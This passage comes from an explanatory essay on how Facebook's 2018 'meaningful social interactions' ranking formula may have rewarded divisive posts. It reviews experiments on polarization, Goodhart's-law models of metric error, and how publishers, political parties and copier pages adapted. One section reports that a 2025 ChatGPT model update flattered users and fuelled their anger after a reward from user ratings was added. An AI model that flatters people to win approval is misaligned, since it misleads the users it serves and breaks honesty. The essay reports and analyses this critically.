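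Some observers worried about Meta's influence on which questions were studied. In *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a commentary from CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, one expert notes that "what data is made available shapes what is asked and answered". This doesn't make the results wrong, but it helps to explain why the team tested features such as reshares and chronological order and did not publish a comparison of the MSI formula with the one it replaced.

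An experiment focused more narrowly on hostile posts did find an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,256 people on X during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds, so the researchers did not need X's cooperation.

A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as polarizing, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days with their ordinary feed, some participants spent a week with these posts moved far down the feed, while others spent a week with extra ones inserted. Each group had its own control group.

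| | Fewer polarizing posts | More polarizing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while scrolling, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The shifts in warmth are small and the estimates are imprecise. For the group that saw fewer polarizing posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But changes of similar size in opposite directions make chance a less likely explanation, and only a quarter of participants noticed any effect on their experience of X. The changes in anger and sadness were probably short-lived, because they did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

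One of the study's secondary findings was that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but polarizing political posts drew no more than milder ones. If Facebook users behaved the same way, a formula that rewards engagement would promote political posts in general without favouring the most hostile ones, which complicates the case against MSI. But Piccardi and colleagues studied X, whose users differ from Facebook's, and they did not test MSI's weights.

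A later, much longer experiment included Facebook. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some of the 9,386 participants kept their ordinary feeds, and the rest got one of five alternatives. One alternative ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and lower if they were insulting. Another added news from reliable sources.

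Across all five alternatives, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers think the effect could be larger if a platform made the change for everyone, because users would influence each other and creators would have a reason to adapt. Their extension also worked only on computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones.

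None of these experiments tested the 2018 change. They took place years later, some on other platforms, and none compared MSI with the formula it replaced. Like Facebook's own tests on samples of users, they would also miss any harm MSI did by changing what politicians and publishers wrote.

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) study the 2018 change more directly in *Ranking for engagement*. They begin with a mathematical model in which people with extreme views are more likely than moderates to like and share articles. In the model, putting more weight on likes and shares increases engagement, misinformation and polarization. But if moderates are just as likely to like and share, the extra weight pulls readers towards accurate, moderate articles instead.

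The researchers then looked for the predicted effect in opinion polls. In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after January 2018. The first group became more likely to place themselves outside the political centre, by about five percentage points relative to the second. In the United States, where the survey data identified Facebook users, they also found signs of increased polarization.

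This is the only evidence here that connects the 2018 change to people's attitudes, and it has serious weaknesses. The Italian survey had no question about Facebook, so the internet users included people who read newspaper websites but never used Facebook. Italy also had a general election in March 2018, after a campaign fought heavily online. The result held when the researchers left out interviews from before the vote, but the election and the months of coalition talks that followed could still have affected internet users differently. Two of the three authors also worked on the study of news links, so the two papers are not fully independent.

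### How strong the evidence is for each claim

Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) formula probably favoured divisive posts. It gave a hostile comment as many points as a kind one, and people with the strongest views were the most likely to comment on news. Facebook's researchers found harmful material concentrated in the posts that the formula rewarded, and the company's tests suggest that weakening one part of the formula reduced false content. The size of the effect is unknown. The outside studies that find a shift in 2018 can't separate the effect of MSI from that of other events, and the largest dataset shows only a moderate and temporary change in partisan reading.

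MSI plausibly also changed what people published, and for some producers it probably did. Party staff and publishers told Facebook that they had adapted their posts to the new ranking, though some had reasons to complain. The apparent fall in non-political posts from pages and groups, if real, would fit a change in publishing. But no study has measured how the tone of a large sample of posts changed after January 2018 and compared it with the tone of the same producers' posts elsewhere.

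The claim that MSI polarized Facebook's users is plausible but unproven. Hostile posts can make people slightly colder towards the other party, at least for a few days. But large changes to the feed in 2020 had no detectable effect on attitudes, and the survey evidence from 2018 is too indirect to settle the question. Facebook was better placed to find out, because it ran tests before the launch and again in August 2018, when they showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments. It could have asked the people in those tests how they felt about their political opponents, but it has not published any such comparison.

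## How a ranking system exploits the errors in its metric

Facebook's formula could favour arguments without anyone at the company wanting it to. A ranking system sorts posts by their scores, and a post can reach the top either because people would value it or because its score is too high. Posts whose scores are too high are therefore more common at the top of the list than in the rest of it.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four kinds. In regressional Goodhart, the metric contains random error. In extremal Goodhart, the metric's relation to the goal changes at extreme values. In causal Goodhart, acting on the metric breaks its link to the goal, for instance because someone has mistaken a sign of the goal for its cause. Adversarial Goodhart involves people with goals of their own, such as publishers who tailor their writing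 to the ranking formula.

### Why mistakes collect at the top

Suppose a model scores 1,000 candidate videos for a viewer who would enjoy 100 of them. It gives high scores to 80 of those 100 and to 90 of the other 900. The model is wrong about 110 videos, or 11%. But if the feed shows only the 170 high-scoring videos, 53% of what the viewer sees is a mistake. The model misjudges only 10% of the disappointing videos, but there are so many of them that these errors outnumber the good picks.

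The same thing happens with finer scores. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model is:

metric = goal + random error

An item that scores very high on a metric probably has a high true value, but it probably also has a large positive error, so its true value is usually lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall players may be better on average, but the tallest one available is probably not the best. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact metric can avoid this problem.

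With survey predictions, the size of the gap depends on the correlation between predictions and answers, which one platform put at around 0.2. If the relation is a straight line, and both quantities are in standard deviations above average, then for a video with a predicted satisfaction of 2:

expected reported satisfaction = correlation × predicted satisfaction = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

If predictions and survey answers both follow a bell curve, this video's prediction is higher than about 98% of predictions, but its expected survey answer is higher than only about 66% of answers.

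The predictions may identify what viewers value better than the correlation of 0.2 suggests, because a single survey answer is noisy too. Suppose the answers have a correlation of 0.5 with viewers' considered judgement, and the model predicts the answers only by predicting this judgement. The correlation between prediction and judgement is then 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the video's expected value doubles to 0.8 standard deviations above average. But the correlation with their judgement could also be lower than 0.2 if predictions and answers share an error. For example, a model can correctly predict that viewers will give a convincing falsehood five stars.

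Even when scores contain random error, the highest-scoring video is still likely to be better than an average one. If every score is equally unreliable, correcting for the error moves all scores towards the average by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. The order can change when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, suppose the average video gets 3.5 stars, a new video has an estimate of 4.8 based on a few ratings, and an established one has an estimate of 4.3 based on many. If only 20% of a new video's lead over the average is usually real, compared with 70% of an established video's, the corrected estimates are 3.76 for the new video and 4.06 for the established one, which now ranks higher.

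*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because statisticians know how to make such corrections. A company that compares its predictions with survey answers, as YouTube says it does, can work out how large the corrections should be. But these corrections only bring the scores closer to the survey answers, which may still differ from what viewers value.

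Very large errors do more damage, even if they are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of over-optimizing a metric depends on how its errors are distributed, especially how often extreme ones occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

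A software fault might add 10 points to the score of one video in 10,000, regardless of quality, on a scale that normally runs from 1 to 5. If a system picks from 500 candidates, there is about a 5% chance that any of them has a faulty score. A system that picks the top 100 from a million candidates would fill nearly all of those places with videos that have faulty scores, so its picks would be about as good as a random selection. If the fault mainly affected bad videos, the picks would be worse than random.

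### When more engagement stops meaning more value

People may well engage more with the ordinary posts they like more. But Mark Zuckerberg said that engagement rises as content gets close to the limit of what the rules allow, even when people say they dislike it. If he was right, higher engagement near that limit doesn't mean that people like the content more.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe one version of extremal Goodhart in which the relation between metric and goal changes at a threshold. With engagement as the metric and value as the goal, their model becomes:

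value = engagement + x, up to the threshold
value = engagement + y, above the threshold

If the threshold is 8, with x = 0 and y = −7, then a post with an engagement of 7 has a value of 7, but a post with an engagement of 9 has a value of only 2. A system that ranks by engagement puts the worse post first. Analysts could study thousands of ordinary posts, find that engagement matched value perfectly, and still be wrong about the posts their system would choose. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Its readings may predict wind damage well on most days but not in a severe storm.

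An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, fits this pattern. Users were less likely to call posts with very high reach "good for the world" than the average post, and more likely to call them "bad for the world", especially among the top 1–2% of posts. If reach were a noisy but sound sign of quality, the top posts would still be better than average, though not as good as their reach suggested. Their worse-than-average ratings suggest that the relation between reach and quality had reversed.

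However, the analysis is not a clean test of Zuckerberg's claim. Reach depends on an account's follower count as well as on how people respond to a post, and a post can be bad for the world and still please its readers.

A company can reduce this kind of error if it knows where the relation between its metric and user value changes. According to BNN Bloomberg (2018), Zuckerberg said in November 2018 that Facebook would reduce the distribution of borderline content, which amounts to using a different formula for posts near the limit of what its rules allow.

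### When comments are only a sign of closeness

Close friends often comment on each other's posts, so frequent comments are a sign of closeness. But if the friends comment because they are close, persuading two other people to comment more won't necessarily bring them closer. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes this problem, called causal Goodhart, as a non-causal relationship between a proxy and a goal, so changing one may not affect the other.

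For example, two sisters exchange twenty comments a month, while two former colleagues exchange two. If the feed starts showing each colleague the other's posts about a tax referendum, they may argue until they also exchange twenty. The colleagues may be no closer than before, and they may like each other less. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example, a teacher raises pupils' marks even though the pupils haven't learned anything more.

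If a company wrongly assumed that comments between users make them feel closer, more data on ordinary behaviour would not reveal the mistake, because comments could predict closeness perfectly until the company started trying to increase them. To test the assumption, researchers would have to increase comments between some randomly chosen pairs of users and then ask how close those people felt.

Facebook's experiments before the 2018 launch tested whether feedback encouraged people to post, not whether it brought them closer together. Some comments surely strengthen relationships, such as good advice from an old friend, but a correlation between comments and closeness can't show how common such comments are.

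### When several signals share an error

A platform may try to reduce errors by combining several signals. This works well if the errors are independent, because a post that gets too many comments for its value may get too few reshares. For an equally weighted average of n signals:

error variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Here σ² is the variance of each signal's errors, which measures their typical size, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two signals. The table uses an assumed variance of 1 for true value and 4 for each signal's errors.

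| Signals | Correlation between their errors | Correlation of the average with true value |
|---|---|---|
| One | Not applicable | 0.45 |
| Four | 0 | 0.71 |
| Four | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Averaging four signals is much better than using one if their errors are independent, but only slightly better if their errors are closely related, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share. With errors that closely related, even the average of a thousand signals could not have a correlation above 0.5 with true value.

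Provocation can create such a shared error in a feed. An insulting post may attract more replies, angry reactions and reshares, and people may look at it for longer. In the next table, a useful notice about a road closure has a true value of 5, and a taunt about rival football fans has a true value of 2. Each signal is an estimate of that value.

| Post | Comments | Reshares | Reactions | Time spent | Average |
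|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road closure notice | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Football taunt | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The notice's errors cancel out, so its average is correct. The taunt's errors are all overestimates, so it ranks first. Adding another signal with the same bias would not help, but adding a survey question might. If the notice scored 5 on the survey and the taunt scored 0, their averages would become 5 and 4.8, and the notice would rank first. The survey underestimates the taunt's value, which offsets some of the overestimates.

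Reactions and reshares tend to rise together. De León and Trilling (2021), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, studied front-page news articles from Mexico on Facebook. Large increases in "angry", "sad", "love" and "wow" reactions were associated with 10–21% more reshares, and the association was strongest for "angry". A formula that adds reactions to reshares therefore often counts the same emotional response twice. The extra reshares aren't necessarily errors, since people may react strongly to news that matters.

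Surveys can share the errors of engagement too. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model each item as having enrichment, which is the value a user gets from it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards. The formula for a rating is based on:

feedback score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

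λ is the weight that the user gives to enrichment. The formula for choices has the same form with a smaller λ, because the researchers assume that people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. The table uses an invented λ of 0.3 for choices and 0.7 for ratings.

| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 6 | 3 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
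| Prank compilation | 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

The user chooses the pranks but gives the documentary a higher rating. Ranking by ratings therefore produces the right order here, though the ratings still overstate the pranks' value. If the λ for ratings were below about 0.56, the user would also rate the pranks higher, and the survey would not correct the ranking.

Choices and ratings depend on temptation to different degrees, so a platform can compare them to estimate temptation and enrichment separately. Anwar and colleagues tested a method for doing this on simulated users and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and it outperformed methods that ignored temptation. Their assumption about reflection seems reasonable for a rating people give after a film, but less reasonable for a question that appears while a short video is still playing.

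They also warn that recommending the most enriching items isn't enough, because people may not choose them. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later.

### When users watch more than they want to

The same conflict can also affect how long people stay on a platform. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that this conflict can mislead even a company whose only aim is to make users happy. They compare the company to a party host whose guest has eaten almost a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might think the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping the host will take it away. Refilling the bowl might have been right if it had contained salad, so the host can't decide based only on how much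 the guest ate.

In their model, each user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a forward-looking side, called system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. After each item, there is a probability p that the content appeals to system 1, in which case the user automatically continues to the next item. They call p the content's moreishness. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. There is also a probability q, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Until it has had enough, each item is worth v on average, and the user gives up W, the value of doing something else. The results for an average session are:

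items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wants and the second covers those they consume after they have had enough. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the expected net value is negative. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish, with q = 0.8, v = 3 and W = 1.

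| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Items consumed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

A company that tested each increase up to 0.9 would see longer sessions every time and could conclude that users were becoming happier, although their net value had fallen from 10 to 1. At 0.95 the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

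Longer sessions can also mean that users get more value. If moreishness is 0 and q rises to 8/9, the user wants nine items, consumes nine and gets a net value of 18. That session is as long as one with a q of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.8, but it gives the user three times as much value. A company that measures only session length can't tell these cases apart.

Engagement can be a poor measure of value even when system 1 is not driving it. Someone may watch a long series of instructional videos to learn what one short video could have taught them. In the model, maximizing engagement nearly maximizes value if no content is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value.

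Surveys can help a company find out what kind of content it has. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing satisfaction with session length. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A company could also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with how much they actually spend. Reducing that gap isn't always a good goal, because someone who never opens the app has no gap, and a change that makes content more moreish may also make it more enjoyable.

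The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often any of this happens on a real platform. It also assumes that users correctly predict how much time they will waste and stay away when a visit isn't worth it. If real users are too optimistic, they may keep returning to an app that makes them worse off, and the company would never see the sudden loss of users that the model predicts.

### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

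Twitter used a blended engagement metric. By April 2023, its algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. Milli and colleagues had tested the feed two months earlier by asking users to judge tweets from their own algorithmic and chronological feeds.

A browser extension collected the tweets the algorithm selected while covering the page so that participants couldn't read them in advance. For each tweet, participants said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it was hostile towards one side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses and analysis plan.

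The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

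The chronological feed contained only tweets from accounts participants followed, so the algorithm added hostility beyond what their choice of accounts explains. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, replaced the participants as the judge of the tweets.

The algorithm's tweets made readers feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the study. The researchers had expected them to make readers happier and less angry, on the theory that people return to an app that makes them feel good. The increase in all four emotions would make sense if emotional tweets score highly on several types of engagement at once, though the experiment didn't test the ten predictions separately. In the 2024 experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, polarizing political posts drew no more engagement than milder ones, so the pattern may not hold for every year or every version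 of the platform.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. Its tweets were less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than those in the algorithm's feed, and they made readers happier.

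But the reduction in hostility was one-sided. The new feed contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the opponents. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the algorithm's. In contrast, ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people's own group in an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion.

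The remaining hostility may reflect what users want rather than an error in measuring it. Some people may want to read attacks on their opponents even after thinking about it, in which case a perfect measure of user value would still promote those posts. A platform that wants to reduce them for the sake of society needs to account for hostility separately. Milli and colleagues tried a version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. It greatly reduced hostility towards political opponents without showing readers more tweets from their own side. Many tweets could tie because the survey had only three possible answers, and the change never moved a tweet someone didn't want above one they did.

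A platform would probably get different results. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected by the engagement algorithm, while a platform might find civil posts from political opponents that people would be glad to read. But the researchers had each participant's answer about every tweet. A platform would have to predict most answers, and with a correlation near 0.2 it would lose much of the benefit.

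### Flattery in a chat assistant

A similar failure occurred in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the models behind it partly by scoring their responses with several weighted reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025, it released an update to one of these models, GPT-4o, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and did not report a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. Before the launch, a small user trial had looked good, but such trials also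 relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

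## How publishers, political parties and creators adapted

Some posts benefit by chance from errors in a ranking metric. People who make posts or videos for an audience can also work out which ones benefit and make more of them. Lars Backstrom, the Facebook vice-president who oversaw ranking in the feed, told Hagey and Horwitz that with any optimization "there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited".

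Producers can adapt to a ranking formula without knowing what it is. For example, a local news page might publish ten stories a week. One week, a story about a parking dispute draws 200 comments and reaches 40,000 people, while the others each draw about 20 comments and reach 5,000. The editor runs two stories about disputes the next week and four the week after, with headlines that invite readers to take sides. A large number of comments was at first a fair sign that a story mattered to people in the town, but after a year it mostly reflects the editor's skill at starting arguments. The platform's model may still predict comments as accurately as before, since it learns from the new stories too, but comments are now a weaker sign of value.

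Researchers who study how people share negative news gave a similar account in an article from Cambridge Judge Business School. Readers are more likely to share a negative article, so a ranking algorithm may place it higher, and the extra clicks could encourage journalists to write more negative articles. The researchers add that even journalists who don't use social media can notice which of their stories spread.

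### Why tests on users miss this response

Before the launch, Facebook tested MSI by reordering posts that producers had written for the old ranking. The invented figures below show how many people a producer could reach with each of two posts.

| Post | Old ranking for everyone | New ranking for 1% of users | New ranking for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10,000 | 9,950 | 5,000 |
| Provocative | 9,000 | 9,060 | 15,000 |

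During the test, the calm post still reaches more people, so the producer has no reason to change. After the launch, the provocative post reaches three times as many people as the calm one.

Keeping a holdout group on the old ranking after the launch doesn't solve the problem, because those users also see whatever producers now write. Suppose provocative posts make up these shares of the feed:

| | Posts written for the old ranking | Posts written for the new ranking |
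|---|---|---|
| Users on the old ranking | 20% | 36% |
| Users on the new ranking | 26% | 45% |

The test before the launch shows an increase of 6 percentage points, and a comparison with the holdout group a year later shows 9. The full increase is 25 points, from 20% to 45%. Both comparisons miss most of it because producers changed what everybody sees, including the holdout group.

Cunningham and colleagues note that many publishers report being sensitive to ranking changes in ways that experiments on individual users don't capture. To measure this response, a company could introduce a new ranking for everyone in some randomly chosen countries and compare what local producers publish there with what producers publish elsewhere. The comparison would be imprecise because there are far fewer countries than users. It would also take months, since producers need time to learn how the new ranking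 works.

### BuzzFeed's complaint

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that MSI was making the most divisive posts go viral, which encouraged publishers to make more of them. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to find an audience.

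At the launch weights, 16,000 comments of at least five words would earn a post 480,000 points, and 13,000 reshares without added text would add another 65,000. If all these interactions were between strangers, the post would still earn 163,500 points.

Peretti wrote that MSI "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". He said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform" and that the ranking also favoured "fad/junky science", "extremely disturbing news" and gross images, according to Hagey and Horwitz.

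BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain, because it had built its business on posts that spread through social media and its traffic had fallen that year. A complaint about harm to society was also more likely to persuade Facebook than one about lost visits. Peretti relied on BuzzFeed's numbers and what he had noticed about other publishers' posts, not on a systematic comparison.

The email is stronger evidence of the incentive than of BuzzFeed's response to it. In the reported parts, Peretti described pressure on his staff but didn't say how many divisive posts they made because of it. BuzzFeed was already known for lists long before 2018, so one provocative list doesn't show that it changed.

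### How much traffic publishers lost

Facebook had warned publishers that they would probably lose traffic, because showing more posts from friends leaves less room for everyone else's. Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from the data firm Comscore that compare the first half of 2018 with the previous six months.

| Publisher | Change in traffic |
|---|---|
| Topix, a site known for local forums | −53% |
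| Breitbart | −46% |
| BuzzFeed | −13% |
| ABC News | −12% |

Ellison and Izadi's Washington Post article *'Definitely not the results we want'* (2021) adds that Mother Jones reported a 37% drop in visits from Facebook and Slate reported an 81% drop in referrals. Vox laid off 50 employees, citing lost Facebook traffic, and some smaller sites closed. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that, after years of shifting policies, the change had finally convinced them they couldn't rely on Facebook for traffic.

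Sensational publishers didn't consistently do better than sober ones. Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost a much larger share of its traffic than ABC News. But Politico reported in March 2018 that two other conservative outlets, Fox News and National Review, were getting more interactions.

These figures also don't show how much of the loss MSI caused. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, compared monthly visits to 136 news sites from Facebook with those from Twitter, which made no similar change, between August 2017 and March 2018. After Facebook began favouring friends' posts, visits from Facebook fell by about 4% relative to visits from Twitter, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a 19% loss to a 14% gain, so the average site could have suffered a substantial loss. Their data also end in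 March, while the Comscore figures run until June.

Chiou and Tucker suggest that news may reach Facebook users mostly through friends who share it. If so, publishers could still reach the feed under MSI, but it gave them a strong reason to write articles that people would share with friends.

Facebook's demotion of engagement bait, which began in December 2017, seems to have mattered more. Visits from Facebook then fell by about 14% relative to visits from Twitter, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. The newest quarter of the sites accounted for the decline. Sites that were good at getting traffic from search engines appeared to recover in January, while the others showed no sign of recovering. Chiou and Tucker think the more skilful sites may have found another way to attract visits or to game the new rule. They did not examine the articles, so this is a guess, but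 it is what one would expect if some producers learn faster than others.

### Negative comments and clicks

In November 2018, a Facebook researcher investigated whether the ranking rewarded outrage. According to Metz, the researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts containing them drew more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. Ellison and Izadi, who name the New York Times and Fox News among the publishers, describe the finding slightly differently. They write that the more negative comments a story drew, the more likely Facebook's algorithms were to promote it widely.

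The difference matters because reach alone could explain the correlation, as it could for the angry reactions NewsWhip counted. The researcher may have adjusted for this, but neither article says so. Negative comments can also be reactions to the events in a story, such as a fraud against pensioners, even if the publisher didn't try to anger anyone.

The researcher predicted that some publishers would "do the right thing" while others would maximize profits at the expense of their audience's well-being. The data covered readers' comments and clicks, not publishers' behavior.

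By 2019, publishers were already hiring specialists to repackage other outlets' reporting, often under divisive headlines, according to Facebook's Civic Integrity team, which worked on political and social harms. The team wrote that Facebook was "creating perverse incentives" for the media. A chart in the team's document showed that small, opinion-heavy sites such as the Daily Wire, Breitbart and the Western Journal got more clicks per employee than the New York Times, the Washington Post or USA Today.

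Clicks per employee are a good measure of how tempting it is for publishers to repackage other outlets' reporting. A newspaper may pay three reporters for a month to investigate a hospital, and a writer elsewhere can summarize their article in an hour under an angrier headline. If both versions get 50,000 clicks, the second publisher gets them at a tiny fraction of the cost. But this temptation existed before MSI, and a chart of one period can't show how much the new ranking added to it. John Bickley, editor-in-chief of the Daily Wire, denied that Facebook had boosted his site's audience.

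### What political parties told Facebook

In an internal note dated April 1, 2019, Facebook researchers reported similar complaints from several European political parties, which believed MSI had "changed the nature of politics. For the worse." The parties said engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had fallen dramatically, so they felt they had to publish far more negative ones. Some said they had even changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

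In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement and that they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. They said they "try not to" attack, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

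These are self-reports, and the published accounts of the note don't name the parties. The researcher who assessed Poland relied on conversations with political operatives, according to Polskie Radio, the Polish public broadcaster. A party that has chosen to attack its opponents would rather blame an algorithm than its own strategy. But the Polish team admitted something unflattering, and gave a figure for it, in a conversation it presumably expected to stay private.

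Polskie Radio quotes a Facebook employee as saying that extremist parties in various countries celebrated how the new algorithm rewarded their "provocation strategies" on subjects such as immigration. This supports the mainstream parties' account of the incentive, because the parties that benefited described it in the same way.

Polish data collected outside Facebook support only part of the parties' account. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the social media analytics firm Sotrender, analysed posts by Poland's major parties for a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that negative posts were more likely to be shared widely after 2018, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before. This fits what the parties said about negativity being rewarded, though voters may also have become angrier.

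Batorski's findings on the posts themselves fit the 80% estimate less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections and more than two years before MSI. The governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Neither finding disproves the estimate, which could have come from a different party. Batorski also looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere. For example, Law and Justice's recent campaigns had attacked LGBT "ideology", but not on the party's main account.

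The evidence from Spain is harder to interpret. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about social and political issues rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. That period began before MSI, and the clashes could account for much of the rise. The figure covers pages about politics in general, so it may not reflect how parties wrote their own posts.

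Research suggests that the Spanish parties were right about attacks. In a 2021 study, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found that people shared posts about political opponents about twice as often as posts about their own side. But the study covered Twitter as well as Facebook, and Twitter never used MSI. Facebook's change therefore probably strengthened an existing incentive to attack opponents, which would also explain how Civic Platform could turn negative in 2015.

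Two smaller Polish parties fared differently under the same incentive. Anna Sikora, who handled social media for the left-wing party Razem, said that "Facebook wants blood" and that posts quoting an opponent's foolish remark reached many people. Her team tried short videos and sharing posts in groups, with limited success. The far-right Confederation party, which formed in late 2018, had 664,000 followers by 2021, more than any other Polish party. Tomasz Grabarczyk, the head of its social media team, called Facebook's ranking a "hate algorithm" but said his party was good with emotional messages.

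Grabarczyk also said Confederation stays close to the "border" of Facebook's hate-speech rules, where Mark Zuckerberg had said engagement tends to rise. The party didn't have to change its style to suit the new ranking, because it had no earlier posts on Facebook. Its much younger and very active supporters also gave it an advantage unrelated to the formula.

### Pages that copied proven posts

Some producers avoided trial and error by reposting what had already worked. Jeff Allen, a senior data scientist at Facebook, reported in 2018 that at one point that year about 40% of the traffic to Facebook pages went to pages that had stolen or repurposed most of their content. The Wall Street Journal published the figure, and beSpacific's *Facebook allows stolen content to flourish its researchers warned* summarizes the Journal's report.

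In 2019, Allen looked at popular American pages and groups built around an identity, such as being African American, Christian or Native American. He found that people outside the United States, mostly from Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they mainly copied and reposted material that had high engagement rates.

Together the networks reached 140 million Americans a month, according to Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021). Allen's report also found that three-quarters of the people who saw the networks' posts had never followed any of the pages, so much of the audience came from ranking and resharing.

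Copying hits takes less work than creating them because copiers don't have to make the posts that fail. If one post in 50 becomes a hit and each post takes an hour to make, a page that makes original posts spends 50 hours per hit, while a copier can find and republish the same hit in a few minutes. Copiers also choose posts that already got high engagement, so features that raise engagement out of proportion to a post's value, such as misleading claims, are likely to be more common in copied posts than in posts generally. The feed then ranks the copied posts by predicted engagement, which selects for engagement a second time.

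A copied joke may be as funny as the original, so a reader isn't necessarily worse off for seeing it. Copying does more harm to the original's creators, who lose some of the audience that would justify making another, and to readers who trust a page because they believe members of their own community run it.

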